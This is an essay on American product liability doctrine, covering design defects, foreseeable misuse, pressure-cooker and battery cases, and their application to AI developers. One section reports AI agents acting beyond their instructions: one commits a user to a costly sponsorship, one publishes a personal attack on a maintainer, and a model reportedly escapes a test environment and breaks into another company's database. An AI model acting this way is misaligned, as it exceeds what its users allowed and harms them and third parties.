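# Product liability for dangerous products as a precedent for AI developers

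## Product liability and the comparison between guns, household products and AI

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay when a defective product injures someone. In the United States it developed around physical goods such as cars, bottled drinks and power tools. In the last few years, injured people and their families have begun to bring similar claims against AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models. These companies face little regulation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects advanced AI to be governed mostly by judge-made injury law until legislatures pass more specific laws.

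Guns, pressure cookers and batteries are useful comparisons because American courts or legislatures have already had to decide who pays when each of them injures someone. Someone can commit murder with a gun that works as its maker intended, a cook can open a pressure cooker while steam is still trapped inside, and a battery can burst in its owner's pocket. AI systems can injure people in ways that resemble all three, and in one way that ordinary goods do not.

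### What a plaintiff must prove

A tort is a wrongful act or omission that harms a person or property and for which the victim can sue. The most general tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, lists four things a plaintiff must ordinarily prove: duty, breach, injury and cause. For example, a driver who hits a pedestrian while reading a text message owed the pedestrian reasonable care (duty) and failed to take it by looking at a phone (breach). The pedestrian has a broken leg (injury), which would not have happened if the driver had watched the road (cause). A broken leg or a wrecked bicycle clearly counts as injury, but courts are much less willing to hear a negligence claim from someone who has lost only money. This is a problem for people harmed by software, because their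 losses are often financial.

The duty of care in negligence does not depend on a contract. An essay in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, says that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that AI developers already owe it when they build, store and release their systems. Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

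In a product liability case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant was in the business of selling that kind of product, that the product was defective when the defendant sold it, and that the defect caused an injury. The plaintiff does not have to show that the defendant was careless. The classic text is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, published in 1965. CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the section, which makes the seller strictly liable, meaning liable even if it "has exercised all possible care". The rule applies even if the victim never bought anything from the seller.

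Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains how courts came to adopt strict liability for products. In the nineteenth century, a victim could usually sue only the party that had sold him the product. *MacPherson v. Buick*, a New York case about an early motor car, let injured people sue a manufacturer for negligence even if they hadn't bought the product from it directly. By the middle of the twentieth century, mass production had made negligence hard to prove because the evidence was inside the factory. The manufacturer was also better placed to test its goods, and could spread the cost of injuries through insurance or prices. Plaintiffs today can bring both negligence and strict-liability claims over the same product. Under California's standard jury instruction on negligence, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2003), judges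 should add the word "also" when the jury is hearing a strict-liability claim as well.

### Three kinds of defect and two tests

Since 1998, when the American Law Institute published its Third Restatement on the subject, lawyers have generally sorted defects into three kinds.

- A manufacturing defect is a departure of one unit from the maker's own design, such as a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass.
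- A design defect is a danger in the whole product line that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, such as a space heater that keeps glowing after it tips over, when a cheap switch would have turned it off.
- A failure to warn is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction, such as a paint stripper whose label is silent about fumes in a closed room.

The type of defect matters because each type requires different proof. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a case in the CALI chapter, the rear axle assembly of a nearly new pickup came apart. The driver blamed a manufacturing defect for his crash, while Ford said the crash had broken the axle. A jury awarded him $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had let jurors find a "defect" without finding that the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. The court reasoned that, without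 that finding, jurors might inadvertently hold Ford liable for the truck's design without the proof of a safer alternative that Texas requires for design claims. The court also refused to accept the breakdown alone as proof of a defect. Many other courts are more willing to infer a defect from certain unexplained failures, under the malfunction doctrine.

Courts can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the product with the maker's own design. They can't judge the design itself that way, so they use two other tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect. A folding stool that collapses under an adult of average weight fails this test. The risk-utility test compares the added expense and lost usefulness of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. A lawnmower without a blade guard fails this test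 if a guard is cheap and the mower would still cut grass with one.

California allows a plaintiff to win under either test, a rule its Supreme Court set in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). A substitute operator with little training was using a high-lift loader to lift lumber on steeply sloping ground. When the load seemed to tip, he jumped clear, and a falling piece of lumber struck him. His experts said the loader should have had outriggers (stabilising arms), a roll bar and seat belts. The maker's experts answered that the loader didn't need outriggers for its intended work and that seat belts would have stopped an operator from getting out in an emergency. The court did not want buyers' low expectations to excuse a bad design. It pointed to its earlier ruling that a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though any buyer could see the hole.

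Elsewhere, plaintiffs may have to prove more. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes a version of the risk-utility test in which the plaintiff must show a safer, affordable and practical alternative design. Sharkey reports that most courts apply some form of risk-utility test but that few have adopted the Third Restatement's demanding requirement of an alternative design.

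This makes "strict" a misleading label for much of product liability law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how design and warning cases have drifted back towards negligence, so that the parties again argue about what a reasonable maker would have done. Only manufacturing defect cases have stayed close to liability without fault. For an AI developer facing a claim over its design, the choice between negligence and product liability would therefore matter less than the names suggest.

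### Cause, crime and misuse

A plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the defect, and that the two are connected closely enough for the law to impose liability. Lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause. A shop that sells a ladder with a cracked rung is liable for the buyer's fall, but not for a car crash his sister has a week later on her way to visit him in hospital.

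A later act by somebody else, called a superseding cause, can break the causal connection. The typical example is a deliberate crime. If a builder leaves a hole in the pavement unfenced and a stranger shoves a pedestrian into it, the builder has a good argument that the stranger should be liable instead.

This argument is limited by a rule in the Second Restatement, cited by Ramakrishnan, that a crime does not relieve an earlier actor of liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the actor's conduct negligent. A landlord who ignores a broken lobby lock, for example, cannot easily avoid liability by blaming the burglar. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to anthrax, recognising that those who hold it have a duty to guard against its theft and use in a killing.

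Victims sometimes misuse the product themselves, and makers must plan for foreseeable misuse, meaning use they did not intend but should have expected. A chair maker, for example, should expect people to stand on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb, but not to prop up a car with one. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) includes foreseeable misuse in the consumer-expectation test, which covers a product "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way". Under a companion instruction, *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2003), the plaintiff first offers evidence of an intended or foreseeable use, and the defendant must then prove misuse. According to *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2009), unforeseeable misuse defeats the claim completely if it was the sole cause of the harm. Otherwise, a jury may reduce the damages to account for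 the plaintiff's own fault.

### Four ways a product can lead to injury

These rules come into play differently depending on how the injury came about.

People sometimes commit crimes with products that work properly. Guns are the standard example. The victim often cannot point to a defect, so the dispute is over duty and proximate cause. In a case involving AI, Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that a hacker had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to steal sensitive Mexican data. Ramakrishnan offers a harder hypothetical, in which a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The model's skill at teaching makes it valuable, but also helped the thief. Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable simply for releasing it.

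When a user mishandles a pressure cooker, the dispute is over whether the maker should have expected the mistake and designed or warned against it. The best-known AI example of user error is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge faulted them for not checking. That was surely right as between the lawyers and the court, but it leaves open what the developer might owe. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that invented citations are a foreseeable engineering risk. Courts do not yet have a settled product-liability doctrine for such failures.

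A product can also fail by itself, such as when a battery catches fire in normal use. The plaintiff then has the difficulty of proving what went wrong. The nearest AI equivalent is a plainly wrong answer to a reasonable question. Sharkey mentions someone who was hospitalised because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom. It is unclear which kind of defect that would be, because copies of a model are identical, unlike a cracked bottle and the others in its batch. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would bring the strictest form of liability. Ramakrishnan doubts that even egregious flaws in a model's behaviour count as manufacturing defects. His reading seems closer to the Restatement's wording, since a model that came out of training as planned has no separate design to depart from.

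The remaining possibility is that the product acts in a way nobody asked for. AI agents can do this because they pursue a goal by taking actions in other computer systems and choose the steps themselves. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a *New York Times* report about a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros. In another case Yao describes, a coding agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and its operator had not read the post. The most serious example so far came in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database.

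Ordinary goods have no close counterpart to this. A battery that bursts has stopped doing its job, whereas the Davos agent was doing its job well when it found the right people, negotiated and closed a deal. Nobody had committed a crime, and the instruction was ordinary. Yao instead looks for analogies among employees and contractors who stray from their assignments, but those are people, and the law has separate rules for them.

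These categories can overlap. The coding agent's operator had given it wide freedom and little supervision, so a court might see careless handling as well as uninstructed action. Ramakrishnan groups plain failures and uninstructed acts together as "behavioral malfunction". They could reasonably be treated separately, because a wrong answer usually does harm only when a person acts on it, while an agent can do harm directly, before anyone has had a chance to check its actions.

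### What "precedent" means here

In the strict sense, a precedent is a decision by a higher court that lower courts in the same system must follow on the same point of law. A judge in a case about an AI model may borrow rules and reasons from gun or battery rulings if the situations are alike in the relevant respects, but those rulings are not binding. A legislature that wanted to protect AI developers could also model a statute on the 2005 federal law that bars most suits against gun makers over criminal misuse.

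Sharkey describes a case that shows how courts apply existing rules by analogy. Readers of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* fell badly ill after relying on it to pick wild mushrooms, and sued the publisher. Other courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products, but the federal appeals court concluded that the book was more like a book about how to use a chart. It therefore consisted of ideas and expression, to which product liability did not apply. The readers would have won if the court had found the book more like a chart. Judges can also decide that an old rule no longer fits. In *MacPherson*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that precedents from the days of the stagecoach did not suit modern travel, although the principle behind them survived.

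The United States also has no single product liability law to borrow from. Tort law is mostly state law, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it varies considerably between states and that the American Law Institute is working to harmonise it. The Institute's Restatements bind a court only if that court adopts them. California rejected the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" from section 402A, while the Texas court in *Ledesma* kept it. The Texas Legislature has also written a special provision for familiar products that everyone knows to be unsafe, such as butter, tobacco and oysters.

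Judges have been slow to let juries decide whether a shop should have screened its gun buyers. According to a Third Restatement comment that Ramakrishnan quotes, one reason is that selling guns, like selling cars, has traditionally been considered socially acceptable commerce. An AI developer that wanted the same treatment would have to persuade a court that releasing a model able to break into computer systems is ordinary, socially acceptable commerce too.

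## Foreseeable misuse in the pressure-cooker cases

Pressure cookers work quickly because they trap steam, which can badly burn anyone who takes the lid off too early. Manufacturers sued over such burns often argue that the cook misused the product. Whether that defense succeeds depends largely on whether the manufacturer should have expected the mistake.

### Intended use, misuse and carelessness

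Intended use is what the maker designed the product for, which for a pressure cooker is heating food with the lid locked. Foreseeable misuse covers the mistakes a maker should expect, such as filling the pot above the maximum line or pulling on the lid while steam is still inside.

According to *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, an In Compliance Magazine article for manufacturers, an early California ruling made manufacturers liable only for products that were unsafe in their intended use. By 1998 the Third Restatement also covered foreseeable misuse and alteration. Louisiana law defines a "reasonably anticipated use" as one the manufacturer should reasonably expect of ordinary people in the same circumstances.

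Anything beyond that is unforeseeable misuse, such as heating a sealed tin of varnish in a pressure cooker. The boundary is unclear, as shown by rulings that the legal scholar David Owen collected and In Compliance Magazine lists. Courts thought a maker should expect teenagers to pour cologne on a candle to scent it, but not expect somebody to throw a beer bottle at a utility pole. They disagreed about whether a maker should expect young people to rock a vending machine until it falls on them.

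Users also alter products, for example by filing down the pin that locks a lid. Courts treat alteration much like misuse and ask whether the maker should have expected it. Owen's list of foreseeable behaviour includes disabling a machine's safety devices.

Carelessness is a separate question, because people are often careless in ways that any maker could predict. A product can then be defective even if the user is partly to blame. In such cases, most states reduce the damages by the user's share of the blame, a rule called comparative fault.

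### How a lid comes off under pressure

Water in an open pot boils at about 100°C and gets no hotter. In a sealed pot the steam can't escape, so the pressure rises and raises the boiling point, to about 121°C in a typical stovetop cooker. If the lid suddenly comes off, the water is too hot to stay liquid at normal pressure. Some of it flashes into steam and throws the food out of the pot.

Several parts are meant to prevent this. A vent releases excess steam during cooking, and on some cookers a rubber safety plug gives way if the vent clogs. Interlocking rims hold the lid to the pot. Many modern lids also have a float valve, a small pin that steam pushes upward. According to the American Association for Justice, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, the lid cannot turn to the open position while the float valve is up. The raised pin also signals that the cook should let out the steam and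 wait for the pin to drop.

These parts can fail, often partly because of something the cook does. Food can clog the vent. It can also clog the float valve, which keeps the pin from rising and the lid from locking even though the pot is under pressure. Some cookers will heat up with the lid on crooked, and a strong enough twist may overcome the lock.

A pressure cooker's design can lead the cook to misuse it. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency responsible for the safety of household products, told owners of a Gourmia pressure cooker to stop using it and throw it away (CPSC, 2026). The float valve was inside the handle, where it was hard to see, so a cook might "reasonably think it is safe" to open a pot that was still under pressure. The inner pot also had incorrect volume markings, which could cause people to overfill it. Stores had sold about 43,500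 of these cookers, and the agency knew of five incidents, four of which involved severe burns.

A cook who opened the Gourmia under pressure was misusing it in the ordinary sense, but the agency blamed the product. The agency's warning is not a court ruling, and the company objected to it. The importer and Best Buy, which sold most of the cookers, had refused a recall on terms the agency would accept. Four months earlier, an importer had recalled about 46,660 cookers sold at ALDI because people could open the lid before enough steam had escaped, according to CPSC's *Tempo USA Recalls Ambiano Electric Pressure Cookers Due to Serious Burn Hazard* (2025). After so many similar reports, a maker would struggle to argue that it could not have expected anyone to open a cooker too soon.

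### The misuse defence in court

Linda Nevle had used her pressure cooker about three times a week for twelve years when its lid blew off in 1976. The explosion burned her face, neck and chest and temporarily blinded her. The trial judge blamed her because she had never read the manual for that cooker or brushed out the vent, and because she had put the weight on the vent even though she noticed the steam coming out more slowly than usual. The maker, National Presto, argued that a dirty vent had let heat and pressure build up until the safety plug hardened.

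The Louisiana appeals court reversed the decision. In *Nevle v. National Presto Industries*, Judge Gulotta (1982) reasoned that the cooker exploded because the plug did not release, and that Presto had included the plug in case the vent clogged. Presto's own manual told owners that the plug would "automatically release excess steam" if that happened, and an engineer testified that it should have worked even with the vent taped shut. Nevle hadn't read the manual, but that didn't matter because the manual didn't warn that heat or a clogged vent could harden the plug. The court awarded her $7,000, and her husband $1,142.24 for medical bills and repairs.

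The reasoning is persuasive but limited. A company that installs a backup for a particular mistake has foreseen the mistake, and should not be able to blame the user for it when the backup fails. But the court never established what was wrong with the plug, which was only four months old. A Presto executive testified that he had never seen one deteriorate so quickly, and that similar plugs had stayed pliable under much heavier use.

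Forty years later, a plaintiff with a similar gap in her evidence lost to the same company. Destiny Moore was making mashed potatoes in 2018 when she turned the valve to release the steam and began to open the lid. The lid flew up, and the food burned her arm. She could not remember whether the float valve was up or down. In *Moore v. National Presto Industries, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin dismissed her case in 2022 without deciding whether she had misused the cooker.

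Her design claim failed because her expert only suggested possible causes: a failed lock, an air bubble erupting in the food, hot lower layers boiling over, or a misaligned lid. He had not inspected the cooker and did not claim that any of these had happened. Some would not even indicate a bad design, since a cook can misalign a lid and bubbles occur in normal cooking. He also named no reasonable alternative design, which Wisconsin law requires. Her warnings claim failed because the manual already covered the float valve and the bubbles, and nobody proposed a better warning. *With No Expert On Defective Design, Judge Tosses Complaint Against Appliance Seller* (Mealey's, 2026) reports another Wisconsin pressure-cooker case that ended in much the same way.

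With a better explanation of the accident, a claim can survive even if the cooker is lost. In *Loftis v. Walmart, Inc.* (2025), Vanessa Loftis had lost her Instant Pot while moving house, and Walmart suggested that she had misused it. Her expert, from the same engineering firm as Moore's, also gave several possible causes, but he said which was most likely and why. The lid had turned easily, which suggested low pressure and a clogged float valve that had left the lid unlocked. Too much food had come out for a simple boil-over. Loftis also testified that she had cleaned the valve after every use and had waited until the steam stopped. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas refused to dismiss her claim that the valve was badly designed.

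Juries can also find that both sides were at fault. Georgina Perez, the plaintiff in *Perez v. Sunbeam Products, Inc*, suffered burns over 13% of her body in 2019. Her expert testified that the cooker would turn on with its lid in any of five positions, only one of which locked it properly. Edwards (2024) reports that the makers accused her of misusing the cooker and ignoring the instructions. But in August 2018 they had told federal regulators about twenty incidents in which a cooker built up pressure without the lid properly locked. The jury assigned 10% of the fault to Perez, 27% to Sunbeam and 63% to its parent company, Newell.

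Her 10% share reduced the award much less than Colorado's limits on damages did. The jury had awarded $5.5 million for her injuries and $50 million to punish the companies. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado reduced the total to about $9.1 million, including interest. *Sunbeam, Newell Can't Get Redo Of $9M Multicooker Verdict* (Curley, April 2026) reported that the judge had refused to overturn the verdict.

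Precious King's pressure cooker began to rattle, and its lid exploded off as she tried to unplug it. She sued the importer, Maxi-Matic, alleging that the lid turned the wrong way and that the pot built up pressure before the lid was fully on. A Los Angeles jury awarded her $4.95 million in 2018. But Products Liability Law Reporter's *Defective Design of Pressure Cooker Leads to User's Second-Degree Burns* (2019) notes that Maxi-Matic had admitted liability before the trial, so the jury decided only how much the company should pay. According to Jury Verdict Alert's *Pressure cooker explodes, burns plaintiff*, about two thirds of the award was for future suffering. The verdict is useful evidence of what a serious burn can cost a company, but it is not a precedent on what makes a lid defective.

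### When a warning is not enough

Makers often argue that the user would not have been hurt if he had followed the warning. A comment to Section 402A of the Second Restatement supported this argument, because it treated a product as not defective if it had a warning and was safe for people who followed it.

The leading case against that view is *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was injured when a 16-inch tire exploded as he was fitting it to a 16.5-inch rim. A prominent label on the tire told him never to do this, with a picture of a worker flying through the air. He ignored that and every other precaution on the label, though he said he had thought the rim was the right size. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld the award for his injuries. Martinez did not criticise the label, but argued that a stronger wire in the tire's edge would have prevented the explosion,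 and that competitors had used such wire since the early 1980s.

The court followed the Third Restatement, under which a maker should design out a danger when it reasonably can, because some users will never see a warning and others will be inattentive or won't bother to follow it. The dissenting judges thought the label was clear enough to make the tire reasonably safe, and that Martinez had ignored his own good sense. They had a point about fairness, but the majority still let the jury weigh the label along with the other evidence, including the scarcity of reported accidents with labelled tires.

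Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out that too many warnings can confuse users or teach them to stop paying attention. A company may still be tempted to respond by adding more, because warnings cost almost nothing.

### Whether "foreseeable" means "has happened before"

A warning can also hurt the company that wrote it by showing that the company foresaw the accident. Three Ohio judges disagreed about this in a washing machine case.

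In 2014 Seth McLaughlin was washing a comforter at a laundromat when the machine got stuck in its cycle and showed an error code. The emergency stop button did nothing. Another customer offered to pry open the locked door with a screwdriver, and McLaughlin agreed. The drum kept turning, and after a minute or two McLaughlin reached in. The comforter wound around his arm and crushed his wrist, and he lost his hand. A label on the machine warned users not to open the door while the drum was turning and showed a reaching hand with a line through it.

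The maker, Dexter, won. In *McLaughlin v. Andy's Coin Laundries, L.L.C.* (2018), Judge Myers wrote for the majority that the misuse was unforeseeable because no Dexter employee had known of anyone prying a door open and reaching into a moving drum. A man with forty years in the business had testified that customers were well known for prying doors open, but normally after the cycle had ended.

Judge Miller agreed that Dexter should win, but rejected this reasoning. He wrote that the question was whether the misuse was "foreseeable, not unprecedented". Dexter had put a label on the machine warning against opening the door and reaching in, so it must have foreseen that people might do both. He thought the screwdriver was a minor detail. He ruled for Dexter because McLaughlin had watched the drum turning and knowingly taken the risk.

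Much of the disagreement is about how precisely to describe the accident. Almost any accident can be called unprecedented if it is described in enough detail, or foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough. Miller's reading seems to fit the word "foreseeable" better. If a misuse counted as foreseeable only after it had happened, the first person harmed by a predictable mistake would usually lose their case. A defender of the majority could answer that Miller's rule penalises companies for writing warnings.

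That worry matters for AI developers because many of them publish lists of their models' risks. Suppose a developer lists the risk that people will rely on wrong answers about drug doses, and a user does so and falls ill. On the majority's reasoning, the developer could argue that it had never heard of such a case, though each report it received would weaken that argument. On Miller's reasoning, the list itself would probably defeat the argument.

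A nervous lawyer might therefore want the list to be short and vague. *In Compliance Magazine* describes the same temptation among manufacturers, who fear that a court will treat a hazard in their risk assessment as an admission that the hazard was foreseeable. A federal evidence rule generally stops plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the product was defective. The rule doesn't protect a list of risks published before the accident.

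Leaving a risk off the list probably wouldn't help the developer much, though. The jury in the tire case saw an internal test request from 1976, in which B.F. Goodrich staff anticipated that a mismatched tire would break. A jury could also see a developer's internal safety tests. Foresight is only part of what a plaintiff must prove, too. A developer that published the list would lose one defence, which its own records might have defeated anyway.

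The obviousness of the danger should also matter more in practice for washing machines than for chatbots. McLaughlin could see the drum turning, but a wrong dose from a chatbot looks just like a right one. In August 2026 the law firm McGuireWoods reported that a federal appeals court had found no duty to warn about the obvious danger of getting off a moving tractor. But the court left room for failure-to-warn claims over innovations such as AI and automation.

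### Weighing the cost of a guard

If a court accepts that a user's mistake was foreseeable, the resulting injuries count in the risk-utility test. As a hypothetical example, suppose a maker sells a million pressure cookers and could fit each one with a better lid lock for $2. Over the life of the cookers, the lock would prevent 60 burns, each costing $50,000 on average.

- Cost of the lock: 1,000,000 × $2 = $2 million
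- Harm prevented: 60 × $50,000 = $3 million

The lock is worth $1 million more than it costs, which is a strong argument that the cooker is defective without it. The lock would break even if it prevented 40 burns. If it prevented only 30, it would save $1.5 million and cost $2 million, so the maker would have a good reason to leave it out.

A ruling on foreseeability could by itself change the result. If 30 of the 60 people had levered the lid off with a screwdriver, and a court considered this unforeseeable, their burns would no longer count in the calculation and the maker would win.

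Real cases rarely provide such exact numbers. The Gourmia warning mentions four severe burns among about 43,500 cookers, or roughly 92 per million, so 60 is a plausible guess. The value of preventing a burn is much harder to estimate. The juries in the King and Perez cases put the harm at about $5 million, before any reductions, and at that figure preventing a single burn would cover the cost of all million locks. But those injuries were unusually bad, and most burns would cost far less.

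The lock might also make the cooker less useful or less safe, and the Texas Supreme Court requires plaintiffs to count any such loss. If the lock jammed on one cooker in 200 and each repair cost $300, repairs would add another $1.5 million to the total cost, and the original 60 burns would no longer justify the lock. According to a note to the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, a design is not automatically defective just because the plaintiff's alternative is better on balance.

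Courts may insist on weighing a design's risks against its benefits even when people ignored warnings. The law firm Porter Wright (2025) describes an Ohio appeal in which both the man who died and the operator had failed to follow various warnings. The judges still revived the design claim because the trial court had not fully compared the risks and benefits.

Designers should therefore guard against predictable mistakes where a guard is feasible, and use warnings for the dangers that remain. They can find many of these mistakes before the product goes on sale by watching people use a prototype, as In Compliance Magazine recommends. A chatbot developer that did this with lawyers would soon see some of them copy invented citations into their briefs. The developer could warn them to check every case, or have the software look up each citation before displaying it. If the lookup is cheap and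 works well, a warning alone may not be enough.

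## Unexplained failures and repurposed parts in the battery cases

Phones, laptops, drills and vaping devices use lithium-ion batteries because these batteries store a lot of energy in a small space. When one bursts, the fire often destroys the part that failed, so nobody can say exactly what went wrong. The battery may also have changed hands several times before reaching the user, against the manufacturer's wishes.

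### How a cell catches fire

A lithium-ion cell contains a positive and a negative electrode rolled up together, with a thin plastic film between them and a flammable liquid around them. A short circuit, overcharging or a hard knock can heat the cell. If it gets hot enough, the film melts and the chemicals start to break down, which releases gas and more heat. This chain reaction, called thermal runaway, can burst the metal case within seconds.

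The best-known lawsuits involve the 18650, a cell 18 mm wide and 65 mm long, which the American Association for Justice describes as the most popular size for e-cigarettes. It looks like an ordinary AA battery but is much more dangerous to carry loose, as Ward (2024) explains in *Litigating lithium-ion battery explosions*, a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers. The sides and bottom of the metal case form the negative terminal, and the positive tip is only millimetres away. Once the thin plastic wrapper wears through, a key or coin can connect the two and short the cell.

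The big manufacturers expect other companies to build these cells into sealed packs. A pack contains a circuit board that guards against overcharging and short circuits, and the customer can't easily get at the cells. Engineers therefore use "battery" only for the finished pack with its safeguards, although shops and judges often call a single cell a battery too. Many vaping devices take loose cells, so vape shops sell them singly, and people carry spares in their pockets.

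### Inferring a defect from the failure

A plaintiff may be unable to show that a burnt cell departed from the maker's design. A speck of metal in the rolled electrodes or a tear in the separator film could have started the fire, and the fire would have destroyed the evidence of either.

Under the malfunction doctrine, set out in section 3 of the Third Restatement, a jury may infer that a product was defective when sold, even without proof of a specific defect. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have been caused solely by something else. The doctrine grew out of an older negligence rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that rarely happens without it.

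New York's highest court applied this reasoning to a fatal kitchen fire in *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (2003). The victim's family blamed the refrigerator's wiring, while the defendants relied on a fire marshal who had blamed grease on the stove. The family couldn't identify a particular flaw in the wiring, but their experts said the fire had started in the refrigerator and ruled out the stove. The court held that this was enough to let a jury decide.

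Texas judges are more reluctant. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ridgway* (2004), a two-year-old pickup caught fire while its third owner was driving it. The Texas Supreme Court had never adopted section 3, and said the section would generally apply only to new or nearly new products anyway. Earlier owners had altered and repaired the truck, so a factory defect was only one of several plausible causes. The same reasoning would weaken a claim by the owner of an old cell that has been charged hundreds of times.

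Defendants in battery cases can suggest many other causes. Ward's list of common misuse arguments includes the wrong charger, overcharging, physical damage, heat, water and age. Plaintiffs can answer that the maker should have foreseen such misuse, but that doesn't support an inference that the battery had a manufacturing defect. For example, if a cheap charger overheated a sound cell, the fire isn't evidence of such a defect.

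Suppose 100 loose cells burst in people's pockets, 60 because of metal objects, 30 because of manufacturing defects, and 10 because of bad chargers or rough handling. If a plaintiff proves only that his cell burst in his pocket, there is a 30% chance that a defect caused it, and he needs more than 50%. If he also proves that his pocket contained no metal, that rules out the 60 metal cases and raises the chance to 30 in 40, or 75%. He should therefore keep the trousers, the charger and the remains of the cell as evidence of the cause.

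Plaintiffs whose keys did short the cell need a different argument, because keys might have shorted any bare cell. They can claim that the design was defective because it lacked protection, or that the warnings were inadequate. Ward considers devices that take loose cells "patently defective in design". That is a good argument against the maker of the vaping device, but the maker of the cell can answer that it never meant anyone to use the cell that way.

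### A part put to a use its maker disowns

Section 5 of the Third Restatement gives companies that make parts some protection. The seller of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the seller substantially helped build it into a finished product and the combination was defective and caused the harm. A company that sells sound cells to a drill maker would not normally be liable for the drill maker's badly designed pack.

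Tommy Morgan bought a battery cell and an e-cigarette at a Texas shop called Vapor Sense, and the cell exploded in his pocket. As far as anyone knew, it had never been part of a pack. He sued LG Chem, a South Korean company, and its American distributor. In *LG Chem America, Inc. and LG Chem, Ltd. v. Tommy Morgan* (Supreme Court of Texas, 2023), the companies called the cells "industrial components" for manufacturers of products such as cordless tools and laptops. Joon Young Shin, a senior manager, swore that LG Chem had never authorised anyone to sell loose cells to consumers. The company's website carries a similar warning. LG Chem's *Li-ion Battery Safety Guide* describes the risk of a "disfiguring fire/explosion injury" and disclaims any use of individual cells in vaping devices.

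Samsung SDI, another South Korean maker, has a similar argument and better evidence for it. According to *B.D. v. Samsung SDI Co., Ltd*, a 2025 ruling by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Indiana, businesses must apply to buy the cells, say what they will use them for, and acknowledge that the cells should not be used outside a battery pack. Samsung refuses to sell to applicants with ties to the e-cigarette industry.

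Plaintiffs reply that both companies knew where some of their cells were going. The *Petite v LG Chem Complaint* (2023), filed for Adrian Petite, a North Carolina man who says an LG cell injured him, quotes testimony that Shin gave in another lawsuit in 2017. Shin reportedly said that LG had known since "the end of 2015 or early 2016" that vapers were using its cells and getting hurt. The company added a warning to the cells in 2016. Petite's lawyers chose these passages, and no court has made findings on them in his case. A company can forbid a use and still know that it is common, so the passages don't contradict what Shin swore in Morgan's case.

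The complaint also alleges that LG sold cells with damaged or missing wrappers to distributors, who re-wrapped and resold them. Petite's lawyers plead this on "information and belief" and offer no evidence for it. If they could prove it, LG would find it hard to maintain that it sold only to pack makers. Re-wrapping does happen. Ward describes one of his own cases, in which the wrapper bore the name Hohm Tech but his expert found markings on the cell that were unique to Samsung.

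A maker's knowledge of a use makes that use foreseeable, and a warning can be evidence that the maker knew, as Judge Miller reasoned about the washing machine label. According to *Legal Implications for Misuse of Lithium-Ion Batteries in E-Cigarettes*, a briefing by Morris, Manning & Martin, a law firm that advises defendants, some makers have warned distributors and retailers about carrying batteries in pockets with keys and coins. Those warnings may show that the makers took some care, but they may never reach the person carrying the battery.

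A company that learns of a danger after selling a product may have a further duty to warn. Section 10 of the Third Restatement requires a warning after sale if a reasonable seller would give one. Courts that follow it consider how serious the risk is, whether users are likely to be unaware of it, and whether the seller can identify and reach them. LG could hardly have traced everyone who carried a loose cell in a pocket, so this duty might not have required much more than public notices.

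But LG kept selling cells after it learned of the risk, so for cells sold after early 2016, plaintiffs can rely on the ordinary duties to design and warn in light of what the maker knows. Even the European defence for undiscoverable risks would do little to help a maker that had already discovered the risk. It is harder to say what the maker should then have done. It could have screened its buyers more strictly or printed a clearer warning on each cell. Building more protection into every cell would have cost more, and most cells would end up in packs that already had it.

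### Where the maker can be sued

In many battery cases, courts never reach these questions because the makers are foreign. A court can't decide a claim against a company without personal jurisdiction, the power to bind that company with a judgment. For jurisdiction over an out-of-state company, the US Constitution generally requires that the company deliberately did business in the state and that the claim "arise out of or relate to" that business.

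LG admitted selling 18650 cells to manufacturers in Texas. It argued that Morgan's claim was unrelated to those sales because he was a consumer, and it had never tried to sell loose cells to consumers. The Supreme Court of Texas unanimously rejected this argument, with one justice not taking part. It refused to divide the state into an industrial market and a consumer market. LG had shipped thousands of cells of the same model to Texas. The company complained that it could avoid such lawsuits only by leaving Texas, but the court pointed out that LG could buy insurance or raise its prices.

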